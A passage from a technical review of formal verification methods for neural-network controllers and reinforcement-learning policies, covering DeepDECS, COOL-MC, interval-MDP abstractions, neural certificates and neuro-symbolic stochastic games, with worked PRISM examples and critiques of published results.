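| Robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
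| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

The first check brings most of the improvement. Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the network were always right. These controllers' actual results differed considerably from the predictions, and for the driver, none of the predictions met both limits. The design work took under an hour on a laptop for the robot and five hours on five processors for the driver. During operation, the checks take 0.2 to 110 milliseconds per reading.

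For the robot, they also simulated journeys of up to 10,000 waypoints, and the results approached the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. This agreement supports the model's structure, but it isn't evidence about a real warehouse, because the network's training data came from the same simulator.

The driver data have a different problem. They come from *DeepTake* (2020), a driving-simulator study that recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 and analysed data from 17 of them. The study's roughly two million observations consist of 2,560 measurements from each of 765 situations, taken over only ten seconds per situation. Calinescu and colleagues used 25% of the data for testing and don't mention keeping the test and training drivers separate. If the same people appear in both sets, the reported error rates may be lower than the network would achieve on new drivers. Even if the drivers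 were kept separate, 17 people are a small sample.

### Acting on a set of possible states

A pass/fail check indicates how far the controller can trust a reading, but not which other states are possible. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network instead returns a set of possible states. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to set the size of these sets so that a set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A "shield" then permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. An action is acceptable in a state if some policy could keep the risk of failure in the next few steps below a limit, assuming perfect perception from then on.

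The test was a simulated taxiing task with a small robot in place of the aircraft. The shield generally made failures less likely than one that relied on a single estimate. But larger sets of estimates often left the robot with no permitted action, so it got stuck. At the 95% level, the robot completed more runs than with the single-estimate shield, but at 99% and above it completed fewer because it got stuck so often.

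The 95% guarantee applies to images like those used for calibration, which came from random positions on the taxiway. A shielded robot visits some positions more often than others, so the guarantee may not hold for the images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole system to future work. DeepDECS has the same problem, because a robot that waits more often sees the other agent from different positions, which may change the network's error rates.

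### Redesigning the controller during operation

Error rates can also change when the environment changes. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) extends DeepDECS to detect and respond to such changes in the warehouse robot.

Their system reviews its performance every 1,250 steps, where a step is a move from one waypoint to the next. It starts a repair if the network was right in fewer than 90% of the latest 1,000 cases, or if the robot collided too often or took too long. The system retrains the network on earlier data and cases the old network misclassified. If the new network reaches 80% accuracy on test data, the system builds a new confusion matrix and uses PRISM to find the safest controller with an expected time of at most 15. During the repair,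 a second copy of the software keeps the robot running with the old network and controller. The two copies swap roles when the repair is complete.

Fan and Lin illustrate the need for this with invented counts. At first, the network recognises 200 of 210 collision courses, and PRISM calculates a 93.51% probability of avoiding a collision. After the environment changes, the network recognises only 100 of 1,300, and the probability falls to 78.78%.

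The first percentage is probably too low because of a slip in the model. In the code that Calinescu and colleagues print, the robot collides if it moves on while the variable for "collision course" equals 1, and nothing resets this variable after a wait. A robot that waits for the other agent to pass and then finds nobody nearby can therefore count as having collided. Calculating this way reproduces both of Fan and Lin's percentages exactly, while counting only real collisions gives 98.7% and 79.1%. The slip overstates the risk, but it also makes waiting look less useful than it is, which can mislead a search for the best controller. (Calinescu and colleagues must have used a different version for their own results. The printed code also starts with the variable at 1, so no controller could get above 0.8, and they report controllers above 0.9.)

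In the experiments, the initial network had learned from a very small region of the possible inputs. One test then drew inputs from the whole range, and the other let them drift. Each lasted about 150,000 steps. The table shows averages over the whole run, with random guessing in place of the network for comparison:

| Inputs | Method | Accuracy | Steps without collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
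| Whole range | With repair | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| Whole range | No repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Whole range | Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |
| Drifting | With repair | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 |
| Drifting | No repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 |
| Drifting | Random guessing | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 |

Repair brought the robot just above the required 90%, with almost no added time. Without repair, the robot did worse than with random guessing, probably because guessing makes it wait more often. Average accuracy stayed below the 90% threshold that triggers a repair, so the system can't have spent most of the run with a network that passed its test.

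PRISM's guarantee for the old controller becomes invalid as soon as the classifier's error rates change, and the system may take 1,250 steps to detect the change. At the 20.9% collision probability in Fan and Lin's example, the robot would collide about 260 times in those steps, while the requirement allows 125. The old controller also keeps running during the repair, and stays in place if the retrained network fails its test. Fan and Lin show that the robot met the requirement on average over the whole run, but that average is little evidence that it did so during any particular stretch.

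The result for the new controller is also weaker than the original result. The data for the new confusion matrix include cases selected because the old network misread them, so the data don't represent what the robot now encounters. The repair also updates only the network's error rates in the model. In Fan and Lin's example, 52% of the new cases are collision courses, but the model still assumes 25%. With 52%, the old controller's collision probability would be 42%, twice the model's figure.

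## Learned policies with a finite set of situations

For the systems described so far, engineers had to estimate from test data how often a network makes perception errors. They don't need this estimate if the network receives the model's state directly and only picks an action. For example, a network that drives a taxi around a grid of 25 squares might receive the taxi's exact position, fuel level and current job as numbers, which have only finitely many combinations.

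In this setting, the environment is a finite MDP written by hand, and only the policy is learned. The policy is usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the policy's network to favour those that earn more reward. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that checks such policies with Storm.

### One branch per state

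Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives a toy model of treating a patient, here slightly shortened:

```
mdp

module patient
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [a0]  s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);
  [a1]  s=0 -> 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.6:(s'=3);
  [a0]  s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [end] s>1 -> true;
endmodule
```

State 2 means survival and state 3 means death. In state 0 there is a choice between two treatments, `a0` and `a1`. COOL-MC combines the MDP with the network by a short recursive procedure, which begins with the initial state:

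```
visit(s):
  if s is already in the chain, or the requirement is decided in s: return
  a = network(features of s)
  for every state t that action a can lead to from s:
    add the transition from s to t, with its probability in the MDP
    visit(t)
```

If the network picks `a0` in state 0, COOL-MC adds the transitions to states 1 and 2 and drops the command for `a1`. State 1 has only one action. In the induced Markov chain, the patient survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If the network picked `a1` instead, the probability would be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

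A trained network of this kind is deterministic, so running it once in a state shows which action it always chooses there. TaxiNet needed a table of probabilities because one position on the taxiway can produce many different images, whereas here each state has exactly one input. The chain includes any bad choices the network makes, and Storm computes their consequences. The result is exact for the model, apart from the solver's numerical error. COOL-MC only needs to run the network, so the network can have any size or structure.

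An error rate would also be a poor guide to whether a policy meets its requirement. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses language models to write the weights of small taxi networks directly, and Storm to check the results. The taxi must complete two jobs, and until then it must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then corrected it using a list of its errors, and the new network picked an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0. Accuracy counts every state equally, including those the taxi never reaches, while a single bad choice is enough to make every run fail if every run passes through it.

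### What the network calls cost

COOL-MC builds only the states that the policy can reach. How much this saves varies a great deal, as measurements by Gross and colleagues on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory show:

| Task | States, full MDP | States, induced chain | Transitions, full MDP | Transitions, induced chain | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 5 s | about 0 s |
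| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 | 0.3 s | about 0 s |
| James Bond (video game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 s | 0.3 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | failed |

The taxi policy reaches 3% of the states, while the collision avoidance policy reaches all of them. In collision avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The three objects have a million possible arrangements, and the Markov chain induced by the policy has a million states. The policy still removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough to make model checking feasible, whereas Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP.

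Building the chain takes far longer than checking it because the network must be run for every state. In the 10 × 10 task, this takes about 3 milliseconds per state. The delay is not a problem with a small network, but it becomes significant when the network is slow.

### The environment is still written by hand

COOL-MC doesn't test whether the MDP matches the environment in which the policy was trained or will run. If a patient in state 1 of the toy model survives with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the true answer is 0.72, not the computed 0.86. An engineer who is unsure about such a probability could enter a range and check an interval MDP, and the network's choices would stay the same.

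The full sepsis model has 717 states and 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses. Gross trained a network on it and computed a survival probability of 0.8751, the maximum over all policies (the minimum is 0.633). This match is unsurprising because the network was first trained to copy an optimal policy that Storm had found. The weak point is the model, whose probabilities are estimated from about 17,000 patient records collected between 2001 and 2012. It has nearly 18,000 combinations of state and treatment, so there is about one patient per combination, although each patient contributes several steps. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

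Gross also removed the network's 47 inputs one at a time and recomputed the survival probability. The network relied mostly on the dose of fluid in the previous four hours and much less on the patient's condition. Such a rule can be optimal in the model and fail on patients who differ from the model, and the figure of 0.8751 does not reflect this risk.

A small change to the model can invalidate a result. In the weight-writing experiments, six taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks on a model with three jobs. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0.

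A checker can answer many questions about a changed model or policy without retraining. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a later paper that shares the tool's name, checked a network that orders blood platelets, which expire within five days. Within 200 steps, the stock runs out with probability 2.9% and the store fills completely with probability 1.1%. Replacing the network's medium-large orders with smaller ones hardly changed either probability.

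The policy must also receive the true state. If the taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish 8, 9 and 10 units, COOL-MC can run the network on all three levels and keep every action the network picks. The result is again an MDP, from which Storm computes the best and worst cases.

### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action and then draws one at random. The original COOL-MC kept only the likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep every action with a probability above zero and average over them. If π(a|s) is the probability that the network picks action a in state s, and P(s, a, t) is the MDP's probability of then moving to t, the chain moves from s to t with probability

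Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s, a, t)

Suppose the network in the toy model picks `a0` with probability 0.9 and `a1` with probability 0.1. The chance of moving from state 0 to state 1 is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, and the chance of moving straight to survival is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The patient therefore survives with probability 0.27 + 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.806. This result is still exact because the network outputs the action probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them.

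Gross and Spieker compared the two approaches on three simplified games:

| Game and event | Actions kept | States | Transitions | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road | Likeliest | 123 | 340 | 0.7 | 2.5 s |
| | All | 496 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | Likeliest | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0.0 | 146 s |
| | All | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
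| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | Likeliest | 625 | 8,698 | 0.84 | 1.5 s |
| | All | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, the probability of a collision is 0 under the shortcut but 1.0 for the real policy. This difference probably arises because the requirement has no time limit. If the network picks a dangerous move with probability 0.0001 at each step, it will pick one within 10,000 steps in 63% of runs, and eventually in every run. The result of 1.0 therefore doesn't distinguish a policy that collides at once from one that plays safely for hours, but a requirement with a step limit would.

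The exact method loses the advantage of building only part of the model, because networks of this type usually give every action at least a tiny probability. In all three games, the chain had as many states as the full MDP. Storm built and checked the full Avoidance MDP in 2 seconds without the network, so almost all of the 1,325 seconds went on network calls and the work around them.

### A language model in the policy's place

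Since COOL-MC only runs the policy, the policy can also be a language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) adds a function that turns a state into a prompt and another that turns the model's answer into an action. One of the paper's tasks is Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and otherwise slips sideways. The prompt explains these rules, lists the squares with holes, gives the current position as a number, and asks for only the name of the next action. If the answer contains no valid action, the program can use a default action.

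The policy is memoryless, which means that each prompt describes only the current state. The model has no access to its earlier moves or the reasoning behind them. It can't carry out a plan over several steps unless the state shows how far the plan has progressed, and it can't detect that it is repeatedly returning to the same states.

Language models normally choose their words at random. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always gives the same answer. They tested five small open models that run on an ordinary computer, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the probability of failure, with networks trained by reinforcement learning for comparison:

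| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into the water | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The trained networks did at least as well in every comparison except with Mistral on Frozen Lake, where Mistral's 0 is misleading because it never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, while getting from the start to the goal takes at least six moves and so at least seven states. These counts are exactly what would result if the model always answered "up" and the agent slid back and forth along the top edge forever. Checking a requirement to reach the goal without falling in would have revealed this.

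The zeros for the taxi also need careful interpretation. The models were prompted only to avoid running out of fuel, while the trained network also completes two jobs with probability 1. DeepSeek's chain has six states, and two of the calls returned no valid action, so the result depends partly on how the program handles such answers.

These numbers cover only the policy produced by the fixed seed, which selects one of the possible answers the model might give in each state. A different seed can produce a different policy. In normal use, the model answers randomly and is a policy of the kind Gross and Spieker analyse. Crazy Climber shows how far a result for one fixed choice per state can be from the true value. Their averaging would need the probability of each answer, which Ollama, the program that ran the models, did not provide. Some commercial services aren't fully repeatable even with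 all randomness switched off.

Time is also a problem. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, while Llama took 13 seconds.

The five models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Gross had the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write small networks that act as the policy, which avoids calling a language model for every state. On Frozen Lake, writing a network usually took a single call. All six resulting networks reached the goal with probability 0.822, the highest that any policy can achieve. However, this well-known benchmark may have been in the models' training data, and their prompts included the full PRISM code, while the 2025 prompts gave only a short description.

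### Simulating when the chain is too large

If the chain doesn't fit into memory, statistical model checking is again an alternative. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) describes deep statistical model checking, in which the simulator runs the network at each step of a run to pick the action. (Timo Gros and Dennis Gross, who developed COOL-MC, are different people.) If the network picks an action that isn't possible in the current state, the run moves to a "stalled" state, so the fault shows up in the results. COOL-MC instead substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, which can hide the fault.

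Gros and colleagues used Racetrack as their test, in which a vehicle has to reach a goal line on a grid without hitting a wall. In each step it can change its speed by one unit in each direction, but the change fails with probability 0.2 because the road is slippery. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They estimated every probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and repeated this with the vehicle starting at rest on each square of the map to show where the policy is dangerous.

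On a small track, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On two larger tracks, it exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the map. Gros and colleagues then raised the chance of a failed action from 0.2 to 0.5 on one of these tracks, without retraining the network. They used exact model checking to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve under the new conditions. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line, so most of the loss was due to the policy rather than the higher chance of failed actions.

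The maps also showed faults that the training statistics did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, the average reward rose slightly, but in an area near the start the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper part.

The largest model had almost 150 million states, about 50 times as many as the collision task on which COOL-MC failed. The number of runs needed for each starting square hardly grew with the size of the map. It depended more on the policy, and was highest for mediocre policies, which sometimes crash and sometimes reach the goal. But a finer grid has more starting squares, up to 24,750 here. Each network call took 1 to 4 milliseconds, and the whole study of larger maps used 158,377 hours of processing time.

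An error of 0.01 is also too large to distinguish a policy that crashes once in a thousand runs from one that never crashes. Simulation treats the network as a black box, but it still requires an executable formal model of the environment, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out.

### Policies with memory

Some tasks can't be solved without memory. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) gives an example with three states that the policy can't distinguish. Always going up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. A policy that alternates between up and down reaches it with probability at least 0.9, but it has to store which of the two comes next.

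When a policy has memory, the state of the chain must include that memory, so two memory values double the number of possible states. A recurrent network, the usual kind of network with memory, stores a list of real numbers, so it has practically unlimited memory values. Carr and colleagues compress this list to B numbers and round each to −1, 0 or 1, which leaves at most 3^B memory values. They record how these values change during simulated runs, build a small controller from the records, and check it with PRISM. If the controller fails the check, they allow more memory or retrain the network.

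Between 2 and 16 memory values were enough in the experiments. The largest task had 160,000 states and 9 memory values, giving up to 1.4 million pairs of state and memory value. Its controller had a 0.98 probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle, and the procedure took a little over two hours. This probability is exact for the simplified controller, but the original network may behave differently because rounding its memory can change its choices. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the simulated performance of such controllers is close to the checked values. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that a controller matches its network.

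Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the original network. They prove that computing exactly what share of the network's possible memory states lead to a bad action is #P-hard, which makes an efficient exact method very unlikely, so they estimate this share by sampling, with a bound on the error. The estimate applies to a single situation, so it isn't the probability that a whole run fails.

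A language model's memory is usually the text of everything that has happened so far. On Frozen Lake, each move has up to three outcomes, so ten moves can produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different histories, and each would need its own prompt. At the speed of Llama 3.2 in the memoryless test, running all of these prompts would take more than twelve hours.

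## Neural policies over continuous states

COOL-MC runs a policy's network once in every state, so it needs a finite list of states. A car's distance and speed vary continuously, so a network that acts on them has infinitely many possible inputs. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) divides the states into finitely many groups and calculates limits on what the network can do within each group. These limits become the probability ranges of an interval MDP, and PRISM computes the highest probability of failure they allow over a fixed number of steps.

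Like the policies that Gross and Spieker checked, these choose actions at random. This can help when an opponent would exploit predictable behaviour, or when the controller can't observe everything it needs. Nothing else in the model is random. A known formula determines the next state from the current state and action, and the network receives the true state rather than a sensor reading.

One of the tasks is adaptive cruise control. The policy controls a car that follows another driving at a constant 28 metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and it fails if its car hits the one ahead.

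### Limits for a whole group

Each group is a polyhedron, defined by a list of linear inequalities. The simplest is a rectangle, such as all states with a distance of 5 to 6 metres and a speed of 29 to 30 metres per second. An octagon can also limit the sum and the difference of two variables, which cuts off the rectangle's corners. The sides of a general template can face any fixed list of directions.

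The method has to find the highest and lowest probability of each action within the group. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum x of the previous layer's values and outputs y = max(x, 0), a function known as ReLU. With an extra variable d that must be 0 or 1, four linear inequalities describe this exactly:

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + Md, y ≤ M(1 − d)

Here M is a number larger than any value the neuron can reach. If d is 0, the inequalities force y to equal x, and if d is 1, they force y to be 0. These inequalities and the ones that define the group form a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can find the largest and smallest values of each network output, using two optimisations per action. A network with 128 hidden neurons has 2¹²⁸ combinations of the variables d. Solvers can usually rule out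 most of them without trying them, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The softmax function turns the outputs z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ))

An action's probability rises with its own output and falls as the others rise. The upper limit therefore combines the action's highest output with the lowest outputs of all the others, and the lower limit does the reverse. (The printed formula has 1 − x where it needs the lowest output x. This is apparently a slip, but taken literally it could make an upper limit too low.)

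Suppose the output for braking lies between 1.1 and 2.2 across a group, and the output for accelerating between 0 and 0.25. The probability of accelerating is then at most e^0.25/(e^0.25 + e^1.1) = 0.30 and at least 1/(1 + e^2.2) = 0.10.

These limits are safe but can be wider than necessary, because the extreme outputs may belong to different states. If the outputs rise together across the group, from 0 and 1.1 to 0.25 and 2.2, the probability of accelerating varies only between 0.12 and 0.25. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) presents softmax bounds that account for this dependence by using the differences between outputs.

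The method also uses another set of optimisations to find, for each action, a polyhedron that encloses all the next states the action can produce from the group. If the system moves nonlinearly, as a swinging pole does, the method replaces the exact formula with linear approximations that include a margin of error.

### Two steps and a split

Suppose that accelerating causes a crash in this group, and that braking leads to another state in the same group. The interval MDP is then:

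```
mdp

module car
  s : [0..1] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> [0.7,0.9]:(s'=0) + [0.1,0.3]:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> true;
endmodule
```

State 0 is the group and state 1 is a crash. Over two steps, the crash probability is between 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

Splitting the group narrows this. Let the probability of accelerating be 0.1 to 0.2 in the half that is farther from the car ahead and 0.2 to 0.3 in the nearer half. Braking takes the car from the near half to the far half, or keeps it in the far half. With 0 for the far half, 1 for the near half and 2 for a crash, the commands become:

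```
  [] s=0 -> [0.8,0.9]:(s'=0) + [0.1,0.2]:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> [0.7,0.8]:(s'=0) + [0.2,0.3]:(s'=2);
```

A car that starts in the far half now crashes with probability 0.19 to 0.36, and one that starts in the near half with probability 0.28 to 0.44. The upper limit falls from 0.51 to 0.44 because the car can't be in the near half twice in a row, which the coarser model allowed.

Bacci and Parker split a group of states until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold within any part. To save time, they first run the network on 1,000 random states in the group. If the sampled probabilities vary too much, they split the group immediately. Otherwise, they run the exact optimisation to check. They cut the group where this best separates states with a high probability of some action from states with a low one. The parts appear as choices in the interval MDP because the model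 doesn't record which part the true state is in, and the checker assumes it is in the worst one.

### Why the result is an upper bound

The theorem states that for any state s, any group containing s and any number of steps k, the true probability of failing within k steps from s is at most the maximum that the interval MDP gives for that group.

The proof proceeds by induction on k. With no steps left, the claim holds because a group counts as failed if even one of its states is a failure. With k steps left, the policy picks its next action in s with certain probabilities, which lie within the ranges for the part that contains s. Each action leads to a state inside the next group, and the claim already holds there for k − 1 steps. The checker takes the maximum over all permitted probabilities, including the policy's own, so its result can't be lower than the true value. (The printed proof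 instead uses the upper limit of every range at once. These usually add up to more than 1, so they aren't a permitted choice, but using the policy's own probabilities repairs the argument.)

Unlike the braking analysis by Cleaveland and colleagues, this theorem needs no confidence level because it uses no test data. But it guarantees only an upper bound. The polyhedra include states the system never reaches, and a whole group counts as failed if any state in it is unsafe, so the lower figure from the interval MDP can exceed the true probability of failure. The 0.19 in the example is a valid lower bound only because accelerating was certain to cause a crash.

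### Results on three tasks

Besides cruise control, Bacci and Parker tested a policy that uses a paddle to keep a ball bouncing and one that pushes a pole left or right to keep it upright. They allowed three hours per run, and the numbers of steps are typically the largest they could check in that time. The table gives the lowest and highest bounds they obtained with different settings:

| Task | Hidden layers | Steps | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
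|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small range of starts | 2 × 32 neurons | 20 | 0 (1 min) | 0 (2 min) |
| Ball, large range of starts | 2 × 32 neurons | 20 | 0 (33 min) | 0.63 (30 min) |
| Cruise control | 2 × 64 neurons | 7 | 0.031 (152 min) | 0.62 (29 min) |
| Pole | 2 × 64 neurons | 6 | 0.057 (69 min) | 0.057 (71 min) |

The program spent most of its time building the interval MDP rather than solving it. The full results for cruise control show how much the bound depends on the settings. "Merging" means the program reuses an earlier group if a new one lies entirely inside it.

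| Threshold | Merging | Rectangles | Octagons | General templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.53 (34 min) |
| 0.5 | No | 0.17 (64 min) | 0.12 (52 min) | 0.16 (48 min) |
| 0.33 | Yes | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.47 (70 min) |
| 0.33 | No | 0.040 (176 min) | 0.031 (152 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |

All twelve numbers are valid upper bounds, so the true probability is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 is at least 20 times the true probability. A high bound therefore doesn't show that a policy is dangerous. Octagons did best because they enclose the next states more tightly than rectangles. General templates should have been tighter still, but they produced large groups, which Bacci and Parker suspect eventually overlapped with the unsafe states.

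The short horizon matters even more than the settings. The starting states include a car that is 3 metres behind the other and drives at 32 metres per second, 4 metres per second faster than the car ahead. Even with constant braking, it would need a gap of 8 metres to match the other car's speed without crashing, so it crashes after about 0.8 seconds whatever the policy does. The bound of 0.031 can hold only because the seven steps end before then.

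The zeros for the ball may also have little to do with the policy. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so unless the printed figure is rounded, no sequence of actions can stop the ball within 20 steps, and any other policy would get the same result.

### What has scaled further

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature tools check a single decision, such as whether a policy ever drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A policy can pass such checks at every step and still fail because small errors accumulate. Only three of the methods in the survey's main table cover more than one step, and the computation they require limits the size of the systems they can handle.

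As with any finite model, the number of groups multiplies with each added variable. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) says this growth limits all such abstractions, as does the often unrealistic assumption that a finite model can represent the environment faithfully. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proposes tighter finite abstractions for systems with random behaviour. These could reduce the overestimation, but they still require dividing the states into a finite number of groups.

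The clearest progress has come from a method that doesn't build an interval MDP. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes neural certificates as the state of the art for proving that a system reaches a target without entering an unsafe state first. A certificate is a function V that gives every state a positive number. To prove that the system succeeds with probability at least ρ, V must meet three conditions:

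- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Its expected value falls with every step until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.99, V must climb from 1 to 100 before the system can become unsafe. A positive quantity that falls on average climbs that far with probability at most 1/100, however many steps the system takes.

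In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a second network to act as the certificate. They check the conditions at a grid of points and use a bound on how steeply the functions can change to cover the states in between. For ρ = 0.999999, V would have to reach a million, making it so steep that the grid would have to be very fine. They therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to reach 13.8.

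Their policies have three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They proved a success probability of 99.9999% in under three minutes on average for each of four tasks with two state variables, and in about eight minutes for one of two tasks with three variables. On a task with four variables, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten attempts.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with Bacci and Parker's. The policies of Badings and colleagues always choose the same action in a given state, and the randomness comes from the environment. Their program may also change the policy while searching for a certificate, so it produces a safe policy but doesn't determine whether the original was safe. The networks, probabilities and horizons have grown, but the number of state variables has not. The cruise control problem already had four variables, a position and a speed for each car.

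### Adding an opponent

In Bacci and Parker's model, everything outside the controller follows a fixed formula. Another driver or pilot, however, makes their own choices, which may be hostile. If the controller is already fixed, an ordinary MDP can represent these choices, and its maximum failure probability is the probability of failure under the worst of them. Designing a controller against such an opponent requires a stochastic game, in which each player picks an action and the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the solution is the best result a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

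*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) extends concurrent stochastic games to players that perceive a continuous world through neural networks. The group includes PRISM's developers. In their example, two cars move around a 4-by-4 car park. The red car tries to park, and the blue car tries to crash into it. A network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons maps a car's coordinates to one of 16 grid cells.

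The network takes coordinates rather than camera images as input, so Yan and colleagues can compute exactly which positions produce each output and do not need a confusion matrix.

Each neuron switches between its two settings, x and 0, along a straight line. Ten such lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces. Within a piece, every output before the softmax is a linear function of the coordinates, so the border between two answers is also straight. These lines and borders divide the car park into finitely many polygons, and the network gives a single answer in each. With more coordinates, the polygons become polyhedra.

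Two positions in the same polygon may lead to different polygons after the same move. Suppose a car moves along a line and the network outputs "left" up to position 1.9 and "right" beyond it. If the car moves 0.5 to the right, it stays in the "left" region from any position up to 1.4, but crosses the border from any position between 1.4 and 1.9. The region therefore needs a cut at 1.4. Looking two moves ahead requires another cut at 0.9.

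Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the system moves, each step needs only finitely many regions. Value iteration can then work on regions instead of single states, although each round may split the regions further. The splits follow the network's boundaries, so all the states in a region behave alike and the model doesn't need the probability ranges that Bacci and Parker use. Their method requires ranges because the probabilities from a softmax policy vary continuously within each group of states.

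### Two aircraft on a collision course

*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) applies these games to two aircraft that each carry a collision avoidance system. The system consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with seven hidden layers of 45 neurons each. Every second, the network in use takes as input the difference in altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and outputs one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The pilot then chooses one of two accelerations that follow the advisory, or no acceleration.

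The researchers start from a single situation and run the networks on every state that the pilots' choices can produce, instead of dividing the state space. The result therefore covers only that starting situation, and the number of states grows quickly. In the largest version, the model has 251 states for two seconds and 36,639 for four seconds, and the four-second model took 25 minutes to build.

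A near collision means a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In a simplified version of the game, the other aircraft, called the intruder, is 50 feet higher and the gap is growing by 10 feet per second. Each pilot can change their climb rate by up to 3 feet per second every second. The vertical gap, in feet, depends heavily on what the intruder does:

| Seconds | Both steer apart | Intruder cancels each manoeuvre |
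|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 60 |
| 2 | 82 | 70 |
| 3 | 107 | 80 |
| 4 | 138 | 90 |
| 5 | 175 | 100 |

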